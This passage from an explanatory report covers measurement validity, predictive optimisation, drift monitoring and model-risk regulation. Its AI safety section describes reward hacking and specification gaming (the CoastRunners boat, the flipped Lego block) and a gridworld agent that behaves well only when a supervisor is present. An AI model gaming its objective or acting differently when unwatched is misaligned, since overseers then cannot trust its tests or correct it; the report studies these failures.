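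A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the scores were probably measuring something else.

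Comparing two models can give false reassurance if both depend on the same proxy. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools trained on arrests, whether or not arrests are a good measure of crime. Testers need a measure with different weaknesses, which costs money to collect.

Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to general-purpose models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the framework to examine language models that grade other systems' output. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still gets limited attention when people evaluate AI.

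### The case against predictive optimisation

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix biased targets. Wang and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same case and others like it. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Software that applies existing rules for welfare benefits doesn't count, and neither does an essay grader that imitates human markers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

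1. A decision-making system can be legitimate only if it delivers what its developers promise, which is usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency.
2. Seven flaws undermine those promises. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, targets differ from constructs, training data differs from the people the model will judge, social outcomes are hard to predict, fairness criteria conflict, a proper appeals process would use up the savings, and people change their behaviour to get better scores.
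3. These flaws come from steps that every such system requires, so developers can't remove them without giving up what made the system attractive.
4. Systems in use have these flaws. A search of 387 articles, reports and web pages turned up 47 possible cases, and the eight most consequential showed some evidence of all seven flaws.
5. People should therefore presume that any new system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

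The premise about promises may be too modest, because a developer could satisfy it by promising less. Wang and colleagues present it only as a minimum condition. They think legitimacy may also require public debate about competing values, which a company selling software can't supply.

The evidence about real systems is partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance model. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. They are probably right, but a company can be secretive whether or not its system works.

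Most of the disagreement is about whether the flaws are unavoidable. In 2015, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors, two of whom later worked on the healthcare study, argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case like the umbrella. The healthcare model supports them, because even with a better target, hospitals would still be assuming that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, and a prediction of illness can't show that.

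The same case counts against their claim that engineering can't help. They are right that some mismatch between target and construct will always remain, but removing 84% of a bias would matter a great deal to the patients affected. Whether the remaining bias is tolerable depends on the decision the model informs.

Whether a predictive system is legitimate also depends on the alternative. Human judgement is inconsistent and often biased, and the participants whom Lin and colleagues asked to rank prisoners by risk did barely better than chance. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that officials who use rules based on fixed categories rarely define what the rules are for or test whether they work, and that organised interest groups get their members added to the categories. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules, and that simple formulas often match machine learning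 in accuracy. They also suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse, and that a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday needs less justification than a court.

The demand that developers justify their systems survives most of these objections, because developers hold much of the evidence. The stronger claim, that the systems should be presumed illegitimate, is harder to defend for every application. Wang and colleagues leave it out of the abstract of the 2024 journal version, where they write instead that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". All four authors also contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which is about connecting predictions with the decisions people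 make from them.

The flaw involving people's behaviour is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have ranked patients by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. Younger patients would have ranked higher, so someone with failing kidneys might have had a reason to neglect them. Concern about this was one reason the proposal failed.

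### Accidents in early AI safety research

AI safety researchers found that the same law applies to machines. They worked mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Developers use the reward to specify the task, as they use labels in supervised learning.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as a case in which designers had a task in mind but the system they built for it produced harmful, unexpected results. They described five problems, sorted by where things had gone wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

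| Where the fault lies | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route. |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Developers reward the robot when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision. |
| The right objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | The robot has to tell rubbish from lost property but can seldom ask the owners. |
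| The objective is right, but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. |
| The objective is right, but learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | The robot uses its office methods on a factory floor. |

The vase shows why a better objective is hard to write. A developer can subtract points for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything the robot shouldn't damage. The obvious general solution is to penalise any change to the surroundings:

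reward = reward for the task − λ × difference between the room now and the room at the start

This would also give the robot a reason to stop other people from moving the furniture. Comparing the room with what it would have looked like if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. For example, a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

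OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a famous real example of reward hacking, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

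*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but not the intended one. By 2020, researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 cases. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead. In another, people judged from a video whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hold the hand between the object and the camera.

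A collection like this shows that such failures are possible and varied, but not how common they are, because nobody counted the agents that behaved as intended. More usefully, Krakovna and colleagues predict that better learning algorithms will make exact objectives more important. A stronger algorithm may find a loophole in a slightly wrong objective that a weaker one might never find.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, measured the gap between stated and intended objectives. They built small grid-based games in which the agent sees one score, the reward, and the researchers keep a hidden score for what they want. In one game, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, and the hidden score also deducts 10 if the agent has pushed a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. If the careful route takes two extra steps, pushing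 the box into the corner raises the agent's reward by 2 but lowers its hidden score by 8. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem when the two scores differ, and a robustness problem when they are the same but the agent still does badly. By this definition, the healthcare model had a specification problem, since its developers scored it on costs and hospitals cared about need.

In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind added assurance to specification and robustness. CSET uses the same three categories. It defines specification as making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions, robustness as keeping the system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as making sure people can analyse and understand it. A sepsis model that fails at a new hospital lacks robustness, and Caruana's readable risk curves are a form of assurance.

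### What the two literatures shared

Fairness researchers and safety researchers seldom studied the same systems, but they explained unintended behaviour in similar ways. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that developers needed to change the labels, not the statistical method. Krakovna and colleagues attributed specification gaming to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Researchers in both fields also studied failures caused by unrepresentative data or a change of setting. They could explain unintended behaviour without supposing that the model had aims of its own. The boat agent's reward, for example, was enough to explain its apparent cheating.

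Anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong, but the healthcare model's error could not be seen in a list of selected patients. Researchers found it only by comparing thousands of scores with separate health records.

The proxies also failed under different conditions. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes reward hacking as a proxy leading a system outside a familiar range of behaviour, where it does worse at the true objective. Points are probably a fair measure of racing among people who are trying to win, but they stopped being one when the agent found the lagoon. Laidlaw's remedy, keeping the system's behaviour close to the familiar range, would not have helped the healthcare model, because its proxy was already wrong for ordinary patients receiving ordinary care.

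Critics found both approaches too narrow. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that stating them mathematically hides them from the people affected. Wang and colleagues call statistical disparities symptoms of injustice and complain that researchers concentrate on the software. A court that wants fewer missed hearings, for example, could help defendants attend instead of predicting who won't.

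In safety research, Amodei and colleagues set aside fairness, privacy, security and economic effects to concentrate on accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues widened the field to include monitoring and effects on whole systems.

In one of the games built by Leike and colleagues, the agent can take a shortcut to its goal. It can tell whether a supervisor is present, and it loses points for taking the shortcut only when one is. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore behave well under supervision and take the shortcut otherwise, much as some diesel cars reduced their emissions only during official tests. Leike and colleagues still class this as a fault in the specification, because the reward leaves out the penalty when nobody is watching. But a developer who tests only under supervision will never see the fault.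 Testers of credit models had little reason to worry about this, because a credit model gives the same record the same score whoever is watching. Developers of general-purpose models do have reason to worry, and their safety plans now include monitoring and access controls in case a model has the wrong aims despite its training.

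## Testing and monitoring a model in use

A correct prediction helps only if it leads someone to take an effective action they wouldn't have taken anyway. For example, more than three-quarters of the sepsis patients whom Epic's first model identified at Michigan got timely antibiotics regardless. To find out whether using a model helps, researchers have to compare people whose care involved it with similar people whose care didn't. Assigning people at random is the most reliable way to make the two groups similar.

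### A randomised trial of mammography

The MASAI trial tested AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

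The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| True positive rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

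The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI support, and narrowly succeeded. They didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, there were about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

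The rise in the true positive rate is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because finding more cancers at screening raises this rate even if some would never have made the woman ill. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening instead of 5.0 would by itself have raised the true positive rate to 78%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel also notes that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That may be reason enough for a programme short of radiologists to use it.

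The MASAI trial tested one version of the software. In a later study of past mammograms, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the trial. A programme that installs the update will therefore send different women's images to a second radiologist. The update may well be an improvement, but the trial didn't measure its effect.

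### What an organisation can monitor

Monitoring means continually checking a model's data and results while people use it. It is useful because few organisations can run a trial with 100,000 people, and none can repeat one every month.

| What to monitor | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as applicants' incomes | Immediately | A change in the risk that goes with the same inputs |
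| Outputs, such as the share of people flagged | Immediately | Changes in the inputs that cancel out |
| Outcomes, such as defaults | Often months or years later | Anything that has happened since |
| Errors by group | When outcomes arrive, if the group is on record | Problems in groups too small to measure |

At first, lenders mostly monitor a model through its inputs and outputs. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that a bank predicting defaults over the next 12 months must wait a year to check its predictions. In the meantime, it can check whether its customers still resemble those whose data it used to build the model. A gradual change in the customers is called drift.

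The most widely used measure in credit scoring is the population stability index. The lender divides an input or the score into bands. If qⱼ is the share of people in band j when the model was built and Pⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

| Score band | Share when built | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
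| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The usual rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. Under this rule, the lender in this example would do nothing, although the high-risk band has grown by half. Even if that band doubled to 40% and the low-risk band shrank to 30%, the index would be 0.24, which still counts as a small change.

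A two-sample test checks whether chance could explain the difference between the old and new data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adds up the share of people in each band, from lowest to highest, and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. Here the totals are 50%, 80% and 100% for the old data and 40%, 70% and 100% for the new, so the largest gap is 10 percentage points. With 200 people in each sample, a gap must exceed about 13.6 points to be significant at the 5% level, so this one is not significant. With 1,000 in each, the threshold is about 6 points, and the same gap is significant.

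### False alarms and harmless drift

The stability index uses the same cut-offs whatever the sample size, so it raises too many false alarms when there are few cases. With ten equal bands and 50 new cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that didn't drift, with an alarm threshold of 0.2. The index raised an alarm every day with 50 cases a day, on an average of 1.6 of the 30 days with 200, and never with 300 or more. The experiment used a single dataset, so 200 cases a day may not be enough for other data.

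Significance tests flag trivial changes when there are many cases. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, half of a bank's 100,000 customers were men when it built its model, and 50.5% of another 100,000 are men now. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects the idea that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15%. But the stability index is only 0.0001, and few bankers would care about the difference.

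Repeated testing increases the number of false alarms. A bank that tests 14 stable inputs every day at the 5% level should expect about 21 false alarms in a 30-day month. Calculating the significance level wrongly can produce even more. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) reports that one scaling mistake raises the stability index's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 32% when the old and new samples are the same size.

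Even a real change in the data may not mean that the customers have changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's file for marketing, which adds an enquiry to each. People then look riskier, although they are as likely to repay as before. The index would rise, but an analyst would have to investigate why.

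### Watching the error rate

When outcomes arrive quickly, a monitor can track mistakes directly. One of the best-known methods is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced in 2004. It works like this:

1. After each case i, compute the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. Keep the values of p and s from the point at which their sum was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
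3. If pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving new cases.
4. If it reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the cases saved since the warning.
5. If the error rate falls back below the warning level first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has made 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Its error rate is 10% and the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the model then starts getting 20% of cases wrong, DDM will typically issue a warning after about 105 more cases and declare drift after about 240. If the same change came after 10,000 cases with a 10% error rate, DDM would take about 640 more cases to declare drift, because new mistakes change the average more slowly when the record is longer.

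Gama and colleagues tested the method on price changes in an Australian electricity market. On the final week of data, a decision tree trained on the cases the method selected had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 23.5% for one trained on all earlier data. The difference is about 12 mistakes in 336 cases, which is modest evidence. The method did much better on some artificial datasets in which the right answers suddenly reversed.

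*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) points out that the Drift Detection Method (DDM) adds false positives and false negatives together, so it misses any drift that leaves the total unchanged. For example, DDM would not detect the change if a cancer model started missing ten more tumours and raising ten fewer false alarms.

Monitoring errors by group has the same trade-off between speed and false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks an error gap between patients with commercial insurance and those uninsured or on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. In tests with deliberately introduced drift, doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms to less than a fifth. But the monitor detected the drift in 38 runs instead of 41, and the degraded model scored about 3,400 patients before an alarm, up from 1,800. The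 paper recommends no default threshold because the right one depends on how many false alarms a hospital can tolerate.

### Outcomes that the model changes

DDM works only if the right answer is known soon after each prediction, but some outcomes take years to learn. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022, and its interval cancer results came out in January 2026. Other outcomes are never known. A lender can't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can monitor only its wrongful approvals.

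A useful model can also change the outcomes by which people judge it. Suppose a hospital model correctly gives 100 patients a 50% risk of falling. Nurses take precautions that halve the risk, and 25 patients fall instead of 50. The model's positive predictive value appears to drop from 50% to 25% because the warnings prevented 25 falls. A model retrained on these records will underestimate such patients' risk without the precautions. The hospital could measure the warnings' effect by comparing these patients with a random group whose scores the nurses didn't see, but it would have to justify withholding the warnings.

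Predictions are performative if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues set out the theory in *Performative Prediction*, published in 2020. For a model θ, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it. The relevant loss is the model's average loss on D(θ), rather than on data from before anyone used it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its use produces, so that retraining on that data wouldn't change it.

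In the hospital example, suppose nurses take more care when the stated risk p is higher, so that the actual risk is 0.5 − 0.5p. When the model states a risk of 50%, 25% of patients fall. After retraining, the model states 25%, the nurses take less care, and 37.5% of patients fall. With further retraining, the share who fall changes to about 31%, then 34%, and eventually settles at one third. The model is then stable and perfectly calibrated, but more patients fall than when it overstated the risk at 50%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles like this if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function meets certain conditions.

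### Feedback in predictive policing

A prediction can also change which outcomes people record. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols, and the patrols then add to the records.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, published in 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. A national survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm sent simulated patrols to those areas, and would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would raise recorded crime in the targeted places by 20%. As the extra records accumulated, the algorithm's predictions became more concentrated on those places. The study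 was a simulation, so it doesn't measure what happened in any city that used such software.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained the mechanism mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, published in 2018. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but area A has 60% of past records. A model based on those records predicts that 60% of crime will occur in A, so police send 600 of 1,000 patrols there and 400 to B. If one patrol in ten discovers a crime, they record 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The new records match the prediction, so a monitor that compares the two would find no error. If patrols discover slightly more crime in A, its share of the records grows, which brings it more patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that in their model, nearly all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate, however small the difference.

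As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues proposed giving a discovered crime less weight the more often police patrol the area. Dividing 60 by 0.6 and 40 by 0.4 gives 100 for both areas, which correctly shows that they have equal crime. Crimes that residents report depend less on where patrols go, but the researchers found that including these reports reduces the feedback without eliminating it.

### Google Flu Trends

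Google Flu Trends is the standard example of a model that became less accurate while in public use. Launched in 2008, it used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a week or two before official figures appeared. Google's researchers had tested 50 million search terms and kept 45. On a held-out flu season, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official ones.

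Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in the spring of 2009, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model that autumn. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in 2014, David Lazer and colleagues found that the revised model's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were more than double the official figure. A simple forecast from official data several weeks old would have been more accurate.

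Google's researchers blamed the errors on heavy news coverage of flu that winter, which they thought had led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues replied that this couldn't explain errors that had lasted for two years. They suspected that some of the chosen terms merely followed the seasons, an obvious danger when selecting from 50 million terms using only 1,152 data points. They also suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, could have increased flu queries. Google hadn't published the full list of terms, so outsiders couldn't settle the question.

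Official flu figures came out every week, so late or missing outcomes weren't the problem in monitoring Google Flu Trends. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and independent, the probability of eight overestimates in a row would be 1 in 256. Real errors tend to come in runs, so it would be sensible to wait longer than eight weeks before concluding that the model consistently overestimates, but two years wouldn't be necessary. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

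### Google's 28 checks

Google's engineers had meanwhile drawn up a list of what a team should check before and after releasing a model. Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, published it in 2017, with seven checks in each of four groups:

| Group | Checks |
|---|---|
| Data | Inputs have written rules, such as a plausible range; each input is useful; none costs too much; inputs comply with project policy; privacy controls are in place; the team can add inputs quickly; the code that creates inputs has tests |
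| Model | Colleagues review the model's code; test scores track real-world results; the team has tuned the settings; it knows how ageing affects the model; a simpler model isn't better; quality is adequate for important subgroups; the team has tested for inclusion |
| Infrastructure | Training is reproducible; the model's code has tests; the whole pipeline has a test; the team checks quality before release; engineers can trace a single prediction; a new model first handles a small share of traffic; the team can restore the previous version |
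| Monitoring | The team hears about changes in its data sources; inputs still obey the rules; training and live use compute inputs identically; the model isn't too old; it produces no invalid numbers; speed and memory use haven't worsened; prediction quality hasn't fallen |

A team gets half a point for doing a check by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with 6 points for data, 6 for the model, 5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring scores 1. Breck and colleagues describe scores above 5 as exceptional.

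Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that none of the checks they asked about was in use at more than 80% of them. One team ran a global service but had no way to notice if predictions were poor in a single country. Another said its speech system couldn't be biased because it only received "vectors of numbers", then conceded that it hadn't tested the system on African American Vernacular English. The researchers thought the most important neglected check was whether a model's inputs are computed the same way in training and in live use. Teams often write separate code for the two, and a small discrepancy can spoil predictions without causing any visible error.

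Teams earn points for running checks, but Breck and colleagues offer no data on whether high-scoring systems fail less often. They report only that the scores generally matched other impressions of Google's systems.

### Monitoring in 2026

Laws and guidance increasingly call for monitoring, and companies sell many tools for it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on current practice, including research papers, interviews with engineers and vendors' websites. Software now does most of the detecting and alerting, usually by comparing new inputs and outputs with older data or a fixed threshold. People still choose what to monitor, set the thresholds and investigate the alarms.

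Checks on inputs can miss concept shift, but only two of the 94 sources monitor it. Fairness also gets less attention than drift or computing performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 studies, similarly found more attention to technical measures than to responsible use.

Evidence that monitoring works is scarce. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. The sources with no formal evaluation mostly describe commercial products. They make up 42 of the 54 sources from outside the academic literature, compared with three of the 24 within it. Some vendors cite their number of customers instead, which doesn't show whether their tools catch failures or how often they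 raise false alarms.

The problem mentioned most often, by 31 sources, was finding the cause of an alarm. A fall in a credit model's accuracy might come from a recession, a change in who applies or a bug in the code that calculates income. Retraining the model on recent data, one of the few automatic responses in use, might help after a recession, but if the cause is a bug, it could build the resulting errors into the new model.

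## Rules that assume a fixed purpose, and models that have none

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the decision the model is used for, such as whether to approve a loan. Regulators have therefore tied the duty to test a model to the purpose its owner states for it. That approach suits a model with one function but is harder to apply to a language model that one company uses to draft emails and another uses to screen job applicants.

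### Model risk in banks

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, so using a good model for the wrong purpose also counted as a risk. It called on banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers and to review every model at least once a year.

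SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. Under the new guidance, development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and validation still has the same three parts. Validators assess conceptual soundness by asking whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. For a loan model, they might ask whether the records of approved borrowers can stand in for all applicants. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as how many flagged borrowers defaulted. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

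The guidance also keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. Standing is easy to neglect, and a validator who reports to the developer's boss may find a serious flaw but be unable to stop the launch.

The new guidance is looser in many other ways. It lets each bank decide how often to validate its models, and regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, though regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The definition of model risk now covers only adverse *financial* consequences. A model that wrongly refuses creditworthy people from one ethnic group therefore creates model risk only if the bank could lose money,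 for example in a lawsuit. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that scores applicants with a language model therefore has only a general reminder to choose appropriate controls, instead of the validation guidance it would have for logistic regression. The gap may be temporary, since the agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

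### Intended use in other rules

Developers can voluntarily state a model's purpose in a model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with this short document, which lists its intended uses, the uses it isn't suitable for, and its measured performance for different groups and combinations of groups. In an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, they caution against using it to judge emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs recorded only how the faces looked. A card can prevent misunderstandings only if buyers read it.

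The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has legal power over the intended use of medical devices. It authorises each device for a stated use, and a manufacturer normally has to apply again if it changes the device significantly. This is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain their software regularly, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer might get approval to retrain a pneumonia model for a new make of scanner, provided the model's AUC on images from that scanner stays above a stated level. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use the plan to turn the model into a cancer detector.

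The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must achieve a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's intended purpose and state that level in the instructions. They must check their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify which of the fairness criteria to use.

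Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, because the law presumes that a provider who follows an official standard complies. One draft standard, prEN 18283, covers managing bias. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

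Partly for this reason, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in June 2026. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. Some delay is defensible, since a duty to check for bias is hard to enforce without an agreed standard for an adequate check, but employers are already using these tools.

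### Disparate impact in the United States

In the United States, much of the legal pressure to compare groups comes from the doctrine of disparate impact. Under it, a hiring practice can break federal employment law if it screens out one group at a much higher rate than others, even if the employer never meant to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if they identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refused to adopt. This last step is especially relevant to machine learning because many models can have the same accuracy but select different people. One of them may well be such an alternative, but an employer that trained only one model won't know whether one exists.

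In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that July the OCC told its examiners to stop checking banks for disparate impact. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face class-action claims of bias against Black applicants, women and older workers. American employers' reasons to test their software now come largely from private lawsuits and state and local rules.

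### What a fixed task makes possible

Wang and colleagues explain that such rules suit narrow models because tests of these models can be targeted, well scoped and reproducible. Developers train each model to predict one recorded outcome, so evaluators know what to measure. The model accepts one kind of input and has a limited set of uses, so a test can cover those uses. Other evaluators with the same data and measures can repeat the test and get the same result.

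They argue that general-purpose models lose all three advantages. A developer trains a language model largely to predict missing or upcoming words, and employers and hospitals don't need to know how well it does that. Evaluators instead use sets of questions to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often only weakly linked to any particular job. Companies also adapt the model with their own instructions and further training, which can make it behave very differently on seemingly the same task. A test of the original model can't cover all these versions.

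Narrow models often lacked these advantages too. The cost model that hospitals used to select patients had an obvious but wrong target. Broward County used COMPAS outside its intended population, and the software's fixed inputs didn't prevent this because the county could fill them in for any defendant. The sepsis model's results were hard to reproduce even within a single hospital because they depended on which scores the researchers counted.

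A fixed task therefore makes good evaluation possible but doesn't ensure it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating narrow models has its own technical and institutional problems. Their contrast still holds in a weaker form, because a narrow model's faults are easier to find. One comparison with health records revealed the cost model's fault, but nobody can list every comparison a language model would need.

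Wang and colleagues mainly recommend that regulators target uses and consequences, and rely on technical features of models only as a last resort. Companies can escape a rule based on technical features by changing technique. They cite European rules on genetically modified crops, which cover plants altered by one laboratory method. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which change plants' genes at random and may be no safer.

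SR 26-2 conflicts with this advice because its scope depends on how a model works rather than what the bank uses it for. SR 26-2 is non-binding, so banks have little reason to switch techniques to avoid it, but the exclusion leaves the least familiar models with the least guidance. The AI Act's high-risk rules follow the advice more closely. A hiring tool is high-risk whether it uses a logistic regression or a language model, and a company that changes a system's purpose can take on the legal duties of its provider.

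What counts as fair depends on the setting, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know the setting. For this reason, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, reject any fixed fairness requirement for the model as a whole, such as a minimum ratio of selection rates. They want providers to study how their design choices affect fairness and to disclose whom they supply, and they want the companies that deploy the models to evaluate them in context. They concede that disclosure alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

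### Auditing a general-purpose model in a narrow job

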